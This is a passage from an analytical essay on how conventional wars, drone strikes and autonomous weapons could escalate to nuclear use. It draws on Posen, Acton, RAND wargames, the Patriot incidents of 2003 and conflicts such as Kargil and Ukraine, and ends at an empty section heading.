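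Some of this gap is meaningless, since anyone who writes down one in ten billion or one in a quadrillion means "never". But small disagreements about each step also multiply. Giving each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance produces an overall risk of 1 in 100,000, while giving each 1 per cent produces 1 in 10 billion. Models that multiply a chain of guesses, like Hellman's, have the same problem. When Williams and colleagues asked for the overall risk directly, the middle half of the experts' answers spanned a factor of less than 20.

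Expertise made no difference to the estimates in the Carnegie workshops. Participants were also surprisingly sure how an all-out war would come about. On average, their answers implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that it would follow the path each thought most likely. But for every crisis, participants were split among at least five paths.

Governments still act on such estimates. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in the autumn of 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. Bunn says the condition was a Ukrainian threat to Crimea. Kwong and colleagues write that fear of nuclear use apparently set off a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson that November before Ukraine could surround its troops, so nobody found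 out whether the estimate was right.

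## How conventional war could lead to nuclear use

In 2022, Americans feared that Putin might order the use of nuclear weapons if his army faced disaster. Leaders can also end up considering nuclear use after a series of steps that nobody meant to lead there.

### Four kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. A single shell that lands in a neutral country can therefore be an escalation even when doubling the amount of shelling is not. The study distinguishes three kinds of escalation.

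In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain an advantage or avoid losing. Germany, for example, introduced poison gas in the First World War to break the deadlock in the trenches.

In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but doesn't realise it is crossing a threshold that matters to its enemy. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces advanced into North Korea. American officials considered whether this would bring China into the war and dismissed the idea. China then sent in its army, and the fighting went on for more than two years. Chinese records suggest that the trigger was the crossing of the 38th parallel. Historians had long believed it was the advance towards the Yalu River, much further north on China's border.

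Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940, for example, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

In catalytic escalation, a third party's actions provoke a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. No catalytic nuclear war has occurred, but Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, gives a small example of how one might begin. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence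 ministry said that the report was fictitious, which was enough to end the episode. Johnson expects AI to make such deceptions easier to produce and more convincing, although this one prompted only a tweet, which is far from an order to launch.

These kinds of escalation often combine. The Blitz began with an accident, but the raids that followed were deliberate. Inadvertent escalation to nuclear use would also normally end with a leader choosing to give the order, because a situation that nobody chose had made it look sensible.

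Deliberate and unintended escalation also need different remedies. A threat of retaliation can deter a government from escalating deliberately, but not one that doesn't know it is escalating. Some remedies conflict with each other. For example, putting forces on alert may deter an attack but make accidents more likely.

### Posen's route from conventional strikes to nuclear use

The political scientist Barry Posen set out the best-known argument about inadvertent escalation. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a conventional war in Europe could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. His scenario, which *Dangerous Thresholds* summarises, runs roughly like this:

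1. NATO destroys Soviet air-defence radars so that its aircraft can reach their targets.
2. NATO also attacks Soviet submarines in the Arctic, including some that carry nuclear missiles.
3. Soviet leaders see that their warning system is failing and that they are losing the weapons they were counting on for retaliation.
4. They can see the damage but not NATO's intentions, and a country preparing a nuclear first strike would do the same damage.
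5. Fearing that they will soon be unable to retaliate, they use nuclear weapons while they still can.

NATO could take the first two steps purely to win the conventional war. The last step is the hardest to believe, because using nuclear weapons might bring on the very attack that Soviet leaders feared. A simple model shows when it could still make sense to them. If the harm from a full nuclear war counts as 1, nuclear use looks better than waiting when

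p + d + s > 1

Here p is the chance the leaders see that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack, d is the harm they expect from losing the conventional war, and s is the chance that limited nuclear use would make the enemy stop. The expected harm from waiting is roughly p + d. The expected harm from using nuclear weapons is 1 − s, because a full nuclear war follows if the enemy doesn't stop.

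Suppose p and d are both 0.1 and s is 0.3. The sum is 0.5, so the leaders wait. If the loss of radars and submarines raises p to 0.4, the sum is 0.8 and they still wait. If defeat would also end their regime, raising d to 0.4, the sum is 1.1 and nuclear use looks better. The model leaves out the nuclear taboo and assumes that leaders calculate coolly in a crisis. But it suggests that damage to a state's nuclear forces is most dangerous when the state also faces a terrible defeat. The number of people killed matters only if it changes p, d or s.

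### Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

Armed forces also depend on satellites, radars, transmitters and aircraft to detect attacks and pass on orders. The United States uses some of these for both nuclear and conventional operations, and Russia and China almost certainly do too. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) points out that an enemy might attack these shared systems only to win the conventional war, but the attack would also weaken the victim's nuclear forces. Acton calls this an incidental attack and describes three ways it could lead to nuclear use.

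- The victim misreads the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. If American defences were shooting down Russia's conventional missiles over Europe, Russia might attack the satellites that guide those defences. Washington relies on the same satellites to detect a nuclear attack on the United States.
- The victim fears losing its chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war. American plans include finding and destroying enemy missiles before launch, which requires satellites and other sensors. If China began destroying these, Washington might worry that it would soon be too late.
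- The victim fears for its own nuclear forces, as in Posen's scenario. Acton considers this the likeliest danger when the United States is the attacker.

The Carnegie Endowment, where Acton works, similarly warned in *Entanglement* (2017) that Russia might begin the sequence for launching its long-range missiles if it lost its early-warning satellites.

Acton thinks the victim is more likely to make nuclear threats or launch deeper conventional strikes than to use nuclear weapons at once. The victim might also send its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, which the other side could mistake for preparation to attack.

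Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, expects new conventional weapons to increase the risk that a conventional war turns nuclear. For example, early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range gliding missiles, so a country that wants to use these missiles has a new reason to attack satellites that previously mattered only for nuclear war. But governments can reduce the risk. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states, so if Russia invaded them, the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to give reinforcements time to arrive. Stationing more troops in the Baltic states in advance would reduce the need for those strikes.

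At least one incidental attack has already happened. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that is part of Russia's system for detecting nuclear missiles. Ukraine believed the radar could monitor its operations. American officials told Kyiv they were worried, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The lack of a nuclear response is only weak evidence against Acton's argument, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and so could not have been preparing a nuclear strike.

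### A war over Taiwan

Talmadge (2021), in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, sees two plausible routes to Chinese nuclear use, one of which is deliberate. Countries that have considered using nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, such as Israel in 1973, have usually done so when an enemy army threatened important territory. China is unlikely to face such an invasion, but its leaders care so much about Taiwan that they might use a few nuclear weapons rather than lose a war over it. Defense Priorities' *Why a Taiwan conflict could go nuclear* (2024) adds that a failed invasion of Taiwan could put those leaders' lives at risk.

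The other route, described by Posen, is that conventional attacks may also destroy nuclear forces. China's DF-21 and DF-26 missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. In a war, the United States would want to destroy the conventional ones, which threaten its bases and ships. The nuclear DF-21s seem to have their own brigades, but their launch sites look the same as the conventional ones. Crews can reportedly switch a DF-26 quickly between the two kinds of warhead, so any DF-26 launcher the United States destroys is also a nuclear launcher.

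China's navy also uses the same transmitters on shore to reach its attack submarines and its nuclear missile submarines. The transmitters are large and easy to hit, and the United States would probably want to silence them to win the battle at sea. That would leave Beijing unable to send orders to its missile submarines. Sinking the attack submarines would also leave the missile submarines without escorts.

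China might tolerate any one of these losses. Its long-range missiles are in the west of the country, far from Taiwan, and it may already regard its missile submarines as vulnerable. Talmadge worries about the combination, especially since American forces would also be trying to blind China's commanders. Those commanders might conclude that the United States was trying to destroy their whole nuclear force, and fire a nuclear weapon at an air base or over the open sea as a warning. Chinese experts often say that their country would never use a nuclear weapon as a warning, and Talmadge acknowledges that this part of her argument is deduction.

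Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, in 2015 put the odds of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China "somewhere between nil and zero". In a letter reprinted in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he objects that Talmadge doesn't discuss how high the threshold for nuclear use would be. She too calls the risk "still very low in absolute terms", and they disagree mainly about how much the threshold would fall once American missiles were hitting Chinese launchers. The Pentagon has agreed with her about how this could happen. Its 2019 report on China's forces acknowledged that strikes on command centres for conventional missiles could create "use-or-lose pressures", according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*.

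China's arsenal has also grown since her testimony, from the low hundreds of warheads to about 620. Conventional strikes are less likely to disarm a larger force, so Chinese leaders should feel less pressure to use it early. That could change if AI made mobile missiles and submarines much easier to find.

### Deaths, duration and nuclear signals in four conflicts

Four conflicts involving nuclear-armed states suggest that nuclear danger is not greatest in the wars that kill the most people.

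| Conflict | Duration | Deaths | Nuclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the Soviet Union, 1969 | March to October | Unknown, probably hundreds | Soviet threats; full Chinese nuclear alert |
| India and Pakistan, Kargil, 1999 | Nearly three months | About 1,000 or more | Pakistani threats; disputed reports of missile preparations |
| Russia and Ukraine, since 2022 | Almost five years | Over 700,000 Russian troops, plus the Ukrainian dead | Repeated Russian threats; a raised alert; a revised doctrine |
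| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Four days | Roughly 80, by each government's count of its own dead | Pakistan announced a meeting of its nuclear command, then denied it |

The 1969 clashes began on Zhenbao, an uninhabited river island that China and the Soviet Union both claimed. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards there on 2 March. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) concludes that Mao Zedong wanted to discourage Soviet aggression by showing that China would fight. Moscow instead saw China as aggressive, and two weeks later the two sides fought a nine-hour battle on the island. Estimates of the killed and wounded in that battle vary widely. One historian gave totals of 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese in one publication, and 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in another.

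The nuclear danger peaked months after these battles. The Soviet Union had hinted at attacking China's nuclear sites, but China's leaders ignored the hints until late August, when the CIA's director told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to such an attack. China agreed to negotiate, then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. Mao and other leaders left Beijing. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. Talmadge writes that Chinese leaders suspected that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators was carrying nuclear weapons, although archives later showed that Moscow never meant to carry out its threat.

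The alert itself was dangerous because China's medium-range missiles used liquid fuel, which made an accidental launch more likely. The CIA thought China had fewer than ten of them. The border conflict had killed relatively few people, but it led to a real risk of nuclear use because one side feared for its nuclear forces and its government.

The 1999 Kargil war began when Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. India lost 527 soldiers driving the Pakistanis out, by its official count. Pakistan has acknowledged about 450 dead, but India believes the number was higher. At the end of May, Pakistan's foreign secretary warned that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon" in its arsenal to defend its territory. In July, President Bill Clinton told Prime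 Minister Nawaz Sharif that Pakistan's army seemed to be preparing nuclear missiles, according to Bruce Riedel, an American official who was in the room. Pakistani officials have denied this. Pakistan withdrew, but it was losing ground it had captured, not its own territory, so the war was a mild test of what a nuclear-armed state does when it faces defeat.

In May 2025 India attacked sites in Pakistan that it linked to militants, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The fighting spread quickly and, according to Perry World House, came to include airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. On 10 May India hit Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile flying towards the base carried a nuclear warhead.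 That morning Pakistan announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons. Khawaja Asif, again defence minister, then denied that any meeting had taken place and called nuclear use a very distant possibility. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

The announcement may have been meant only to alarm Washington into stepping in. Still, a conflict that killed perhaps one ten-thousandth as many people as the war in Ukraine involved a nuclear signal and a missile that Pakistan had less than a minute to identify.

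### The nuclear scare of autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv and recaptured thousands of square kilometres within days. Putin called up reservists and said that Russia would use all available means to defend itself, and that this was not a bluff. At the end of the month he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including Kherson, where Ukraine was threatening to trap a large Russian force.

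American intelligence reportedly picked up senior Russian officers discussing when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon. Putin was not part of the conversation. In October, Russia's defence minister phoned his Western counterparts to claim that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Western governments feared that Russia was inventing an excuse for nuclear use.

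The CIA's director, William Burns, later said there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use that autumn. But American officials said at the time that they had seen no sign of Russia preparing its nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping publicly opposed nuclear threats in early November, and Burns warned his Russian counterpart in person, though by then Russia had left the city of Kherson. It is unclear whether the warnings changed Putin's mind, whether the retreat removed the danger, or whether he had never intended to use a nuclear weapon.

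The war in Ukraine fits the idea that imminent defeat raises the risk of nuclear use more than deaths do. Far more Russian soldiers died in 2025 than in 2022, yet the fear of nuclear use was greatest in 2022, when the Russian front was collapsing. In August 2024 Ukraine invaded Kursk, a region internationally recognised as Russian, and held part of it for months, but Russia still did not use nuclear weapons. Losing some border villages was humiliating but didn't threaten Moscow, the regime or Russia's nuclear forces.

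If this is right, AI that makes war deadlier could either raise or lower the risk of nuclear use. Drones have made the front in Ukraine extremely dangerous, but they have also made sudden breakthroughs harder, so neither army has recently come as close to collapse as the Russians did in 2022. A weapon that killed fewer people but let one side win within days could create a greater risk of nuclear use if the loser had nuclear weapons. Deaths may still matter indirectly, by exhausting an army until it collapses or by turning people against their government.

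### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Ukraine's security service had hidden 117 small drones in wooden cabins on trucks. Drivers took the trucks close to several air bases, including Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles as far as the United States, and shorter-range Tu-22M3s. Russia had been using both types to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had a good reason to attack them as part of the conventional war. This makes the strike a clear example of the overlap that worries Acton.

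AI played a secondary part. Each drone had a skilled human operator, according to *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war*, a Euromaidan Press commentary. It also cites reports that Russian defences, mainly jamming, stopped about half of the drones. Ukraine's security service said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. If jamming stopped so many, this backup can't have worked on all of them. The commentary claims that Ukraine could have sent a thousand drones if they had been autonomous. At the American estimate of one aircraft hit for every six drones launched, a thousand drones would have hit about 170 aircraft, more than twice the number of strategic bombers Russia had. But more autonomy would not have made it easier to smuggle that many drones past Russian police, nor would it have put more bombers within the drones' reach.

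Putin told Trump by phone that he would have to retaliate, and on the night of 5 June Russia responded with conventional weapons, firing more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine. Its defence ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian terrorism. Putin made no public nuclear threat over Ukraine's strike. Yet Russia's nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attack on critical state or military sites disrupts its ability to retaliate.

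The strike is evidence against the simplest version of Posen's argument, in which any serious damage to nuclear forces creates strong pressure to use them. Russia lost several strategic bombers in an afternoon and responded with the same kind of attack it had been making for years. Its leaders apparently understood Ukraine's aim, or at least did not assume the worst.

But restraint was easy in this case, because most of Russia's strategic warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which Ukraine did not touch. Russia could still destroy any enemy, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up. The same attack by the United States, during a war in which American forces were also sinking Russian missile submarines, would have looked much more threatening to Russia. Keith Kellogg, then Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raises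 the risk because nobody knows how the other side will react. One peaceful outcome doesn't refute him, since even if such strikes carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear use, 19 out of 20 would, on average, end without it.

The strike also showed that a country without nuclear weapons could use cheap drones to damage a nuclear force thousands of kilometres away. Other countries may now try similar attacks on nuclear powers that would have fewer weapons left afterwards than Russia did.

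### Limits that governments chose

A very deadly war involving a nuclear-armed state can stay conventional, as the war in Ukraine has for almost five years. But governments worked to keep the fighting limited, there and in earlier conflicts between nuclear-armed states. In 1969, during China's border conflict with the Soviet Union, Premier Zhou Enlai told a Chinese commander that this was "a local border war" and that China did not want to expand it. During the Kargil war with Pakistan, India ordered its air force not to cross the Line of Control, even though this made the fighting harder and probably cost Indian lives. NATO countries have armed Ukraine without sending troops to fight, and Russia has not bombed the depots in Poland through which many of the weapons pass.

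Fear of nuclear war is probably one reason for this restraint, which counts in favour of deterrence. The restraint also means we know little about what would happen if it failed. Limits on fighting can break down quickly. On 7 May 2025 India called its strikes "non-escalatory" and said it had avoided Pakistani military sites, but three days later it was bombing air bases.

There are also very few cases. Four conflicts without nuclear use rule out only an average risk above 53 per cent per conflict, by the same one-in-twenty standard that put the upper limit on the yearly risk at 3.6 per cent. Adding Korea, Vietnam, the 1973 war, the Falklands and the Soviet war in Afghanistan lowers the limit to 28 per cent. The true risk per conflict is probably far lower, but none of the nine was an all-out war between two nuclear-armed states in which one was losing both the war and its means of retaliation.

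## Whether autonomous weapons make crises escalate

In Ukraine, in Kashmir and on the Chinese-Soviet border, leaders had days or months to decide how far to let the fighting go. Autonomous weapons might take that time away. Some researchers fear a "flash war", in which two opposing forces of such weapons could turn a small clash into a large battle before anyone could intervene. Others expect autonomous weapons to calm crises, because a government that has lost only a machine has less reason to retaliate.

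### The argument for a flash war

The fear rests on four premises:

1. Competition rewards speed, because a force that reacts first can destroy an enemy that is still deciding.
2. Speed removes people from decisions, because people react too slowly.
3. Opposing systems then interact in ways that nobody has tested.
4. Nobody can call a halt.

The first two premises already hold in missile defence, where weapons such as the Phalanx gun have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre expects this kind of fighting to spread over several decades. He expects that thousands of drones on each side will eventually find and attack targets along a whole front while commanders watch like coaches on the sideline. He cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that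 decided faster but made bad decisions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear forces, Horowitz (2026) replies that many such arguments assume militaries will act against their own interests. Leaders want to control escalation themselves. Armed forces also want weapons that work, and the difficulty of testing AI properly has been a major obstacle to its adoption in the US military. These are good reasons to doubt that any government would hand control of a war to software all at once, but weaker reasons to doubt that one would do so gradually. A navy might let software shoot down missiles, then drones, and then strike the launchers that fired the missiles. Each extension would look sensible, but the last would let a defensive system attack enemy territory without a specific order.

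The third premise is hard to dispute, because a navy doesn't have a copy of the enemy's software and can only test its own against a guess at how the enemy's works.

### The flash crash of May 2010

The model for a flash war is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. American regulators later reconstructed it roughly like this:

1. At 2:32 in the afternoon an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large American companies. Its program aimed to make up 9 per cent of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
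2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then tried to get rid of them, largely by selling to each other. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.
3. All this trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew and prices collapsed. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, and it had lost more than half of that in about five minutes.
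5. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and within about 20 minutes prices had recovered most of the loss.

Each program followed its instructions, but the instructions worked badly together. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, also later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash. In a military crisis, a third party could similarly feed false signals to both sides' systems.

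A simple model shows where the comparison fails. Suppose one side's software answers each incoming missile with a missiles, and the other side's answers each with b. Every full cycle then multiplies the fighting by

a × b

The exchange grows if the product of a and b is above 1, but if it is below 1, the exchange dies out no matter how fast the systems are. With a and b both at 1.5, a single missile leads to about 58 missiles in the tenth response.

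A missile flying at 1 kilometre per second needs 100 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. If each side waited for the other's missiles to arrive before responding, the ten responses would take about 17 minutes, compared with ten seconds if each response took one second. Systems that react to a launch instead of an impact would be quicker. After ten responses, the two sides would have fired about 170 missiles between them, close to the full load of two American destroyers, which normally go to a port to reload. Small drones are slower than missiles and soon run out of battery. Trading programs are not limited by distance, fuel or ammunition.

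A flash war at sea or on land would therefore probably be a flash battle, followed by a pause in which leaders decided what to do next. Nuclear use would normally still require their order. But they would be deciding after losing ships, radars and perhaps thousands of people, without knowing why the battle had begun. Posen's route to nuclear use starts from much the same position. Cyberattacks have fewer physical limits, and Scharre thinks cyberspace may be where AI first outpaces human defenders.

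In other respects the comparison with the stock market is too optimistic. Trading programs interact every day, so their owners can learn how rival programs behave, whereas opposing weapons might interact for the first time in a crisis. The exchanges could also suspend trading, and they later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No institution has similar authority over both sides in a war, and the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed.

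### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The best-documented accidents with a fast, highly automated weapon involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or only with its crew's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March the software of one battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The battery's crew received no identification signal from the aircraft, lacked a full link to the wider air-defence network and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board the Tornado. On 2 April another battery's software reported a ballistic missile, and the battery fired, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

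Between these two accidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that an unknown air-defence radar had locked onto the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but no one was hurt. This was a very small example of the third premise, because one automatic system triggered a warning in another and the pilot then fired on friendly forces.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights, while the Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. A weapon can have a very low error rate and still kill the wrong people if it meets friendly or neutral aircraft thousands of times as often as enemy missiles. The same problem would arise in a long crisis, when ships and aircraft pass each other constantly without anyone intending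 to shoot.

The victims of the Patriot accidents were allies, so London and Washington held inquiries and the accidents didn't escalate. The accidents are good evidence that automatic weapons will sometimes fire on the wrong target under pressure, but not of how an enemy would respond to such a mistake.

### RAND's game with thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used a wargame to explore whether autonomous weapons make crises escalate. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons.

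The fighting in the game escalated until it killed people. "It was a different game after that," the lead author, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other while nobody cared. Wong also said the machines had escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. The study concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation.

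This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from a single game. The same players never played a matching game with only crewed forces, so nobody can say whether they would have escalated less. The players also had no real autonomous weapons, so the machines' behaviour depended on what people thought such machines would do. RAND calls the work exploratory.

### The strike that Trump called off

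On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites that night, then cancelled them. He wrote afterwards that he had stopped them with ten minutes to go, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He considered that out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

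Iran seems to have made the same distinction. One of its commanders said that Iran had chosen not to shoot at an American patrol aircraft with 35 people on board that had been flying near the drone.

The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) credits the drone's lack of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a broader war. Later events fit this explanation. In December 2019 a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it, and a few days later killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. But the lack of a crew gave only limited protection in the June incident. The president had approved an attack in retaliation for the drone that might have killed 150 people, and changed his mind at the last moment.

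Russia also reacted much more strongly to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone. According to *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and Moscow publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Although deaths make retaliation more likely, they don't guarantee it. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but never struck.

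### Lin-Greenberg's games with a lost aircraft

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew on board, so Lin-Greenberg ran seven war games that differed mainly in whether a downed aircraft had one. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to teams of three to five. Each team played military planners advising an American commander on a dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and the US ally Dakastan. Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

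| Result | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to the crash site | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The teams that had lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or shows of force. They joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on another team, who had been told that the crew had died, said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the strikes the other teams proposed were limited. One team chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace.

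Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they read, the probability that all three would land in the crewed-aircraft group is 1 in 35.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, asking them to choose a response on a five-step scale from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose stronger responses to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued. This helps separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of deaths, which the games had varied together. Price might also have affected the teams' responses in the games, since an MC-12 costs about four times as much as a Predator, but the teams that lost the MC-12 never mentioned money.

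All the players in Lin-Greenberg's games were American, no opposing team answered their moves, and a president might weigh public anger more heavily than a planner would. A larger limitation is that the games tested attacks on machines, whereas a flash war begins with attacks by machines. A country whose sailors die in a drone attack has as much reason for revenge as if a pilot had killed them. Lin-Greenberg's games are compatible with RAND's game, because in both the mood changed when people died. Autonomous weapons could calm a crisis as long as they mostly destroy other machines, but that effect would probably vanish soon after they started killing people.

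### More incidents, each less dangerous

States may also take more risks when the stakes are lower. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, and in a further wargame he found that players might be more willing to shoot down a drone because they expected little retaliation. He says drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to Space Daily. They give leaders more ways to respond without starting a war, but also to begin escalating.

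The number of incidents that escalate is the total number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. If a drone incident is a fifth as likely to escalate as one with a crewed aircraft, drones reduce the danger only if they cause fewer than five times as many incidents. Nobody has reliable figures for how many incidents drones cause or how likely each one is to escalate. Lin-Greenberg adds that repeated drone losses could eventually provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

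In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia would probably not have sent 20 piloted bombers, and NATO would hardly have responded so calmly if it had. In this case drones seem to have made an incident more likely but easier to contain.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is less encouraging. India attacked Pakistani air defences with Harop drones, and said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night. Within two days, both countries were firing missiles at air bases. The order of events doesn't show whether the drones let each government hit back for a while without killing many people, or led both to cross a threshold they would otherwise have respected.

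### Showing resolve and restraint

In a crisis, a government wants its enemy to believe both that it will fight if attacked and that it will hold back otherwise. Putting soldiers at risk makes the threat to fight more believable. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but as Schelling argued, the soldiers' deaths would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. A garrison of drones would not have had that effect, which fits Gartzke's point that risking only machines reveals little resolve.

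RAND's wargame study suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Players also found a new way to show resolve. They changed how much autonomy their weapons had, much as a government might put its forces on alert. But an enemy can't see a software setting the way it can photograph bombers on a runway, so a government would have to announce the change, and it could be bluffing.

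RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. A captain who sees an enemy ship turn away may guess that it is backing off. Software would need a rule to reach the same conclusion, and an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it.

### Telling a malfunction from an order

When an autonomous weapon attacks a government's ship, that government also has to work out whether anyone intended the attack. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes a Hoover Institution wargame in which a Chinese AI-enabled system malfunctions and fires on an American vessel.

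Whether the victim of a drone attack thinks it was deliberate or a malfunction depends heavily on how likely a deliberate attack seemed beforehand. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any month that a rival's drone will malfunction and attack. In quiet times, when the chance of an ordered attack is 0.1 per cent, there is only about a 9 per cent chance that an attack was deliberate. In a crisis, when the chance of an ordered attack is 10 per cent, that figure rises to about 91 per cent. A rival that truthfully blames a malfunction is therefore less likely to be believed in a crisis, when being believed matters most.

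The size of an attack may not help the other side tell whether it was ordered, either. Petrov doubted the warning on his screen partly because it showed only five missiles. But if hundreds of drones run the same software, one fault could make many of them attack together, which would look deliberate.

Governments have struggled to convince others that an incident was an accident even when people made the mistake. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had recorded it climbing. Many Iranian leaders never accepted that it was an accident. In early 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian balloon that the wind had blown off course. American officials rejected the claim that it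 was civilian but later came to think that wind probably had pushed it off its planned route. Beijing's false claim about the balloon's purpose had made its explanation about the wind hard to believe.

If accidents with autonomous weapons became common, some governments would also have a reason to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. They could order the attack, see how the enemy reacted and then blame the software.

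### What governments could agree on

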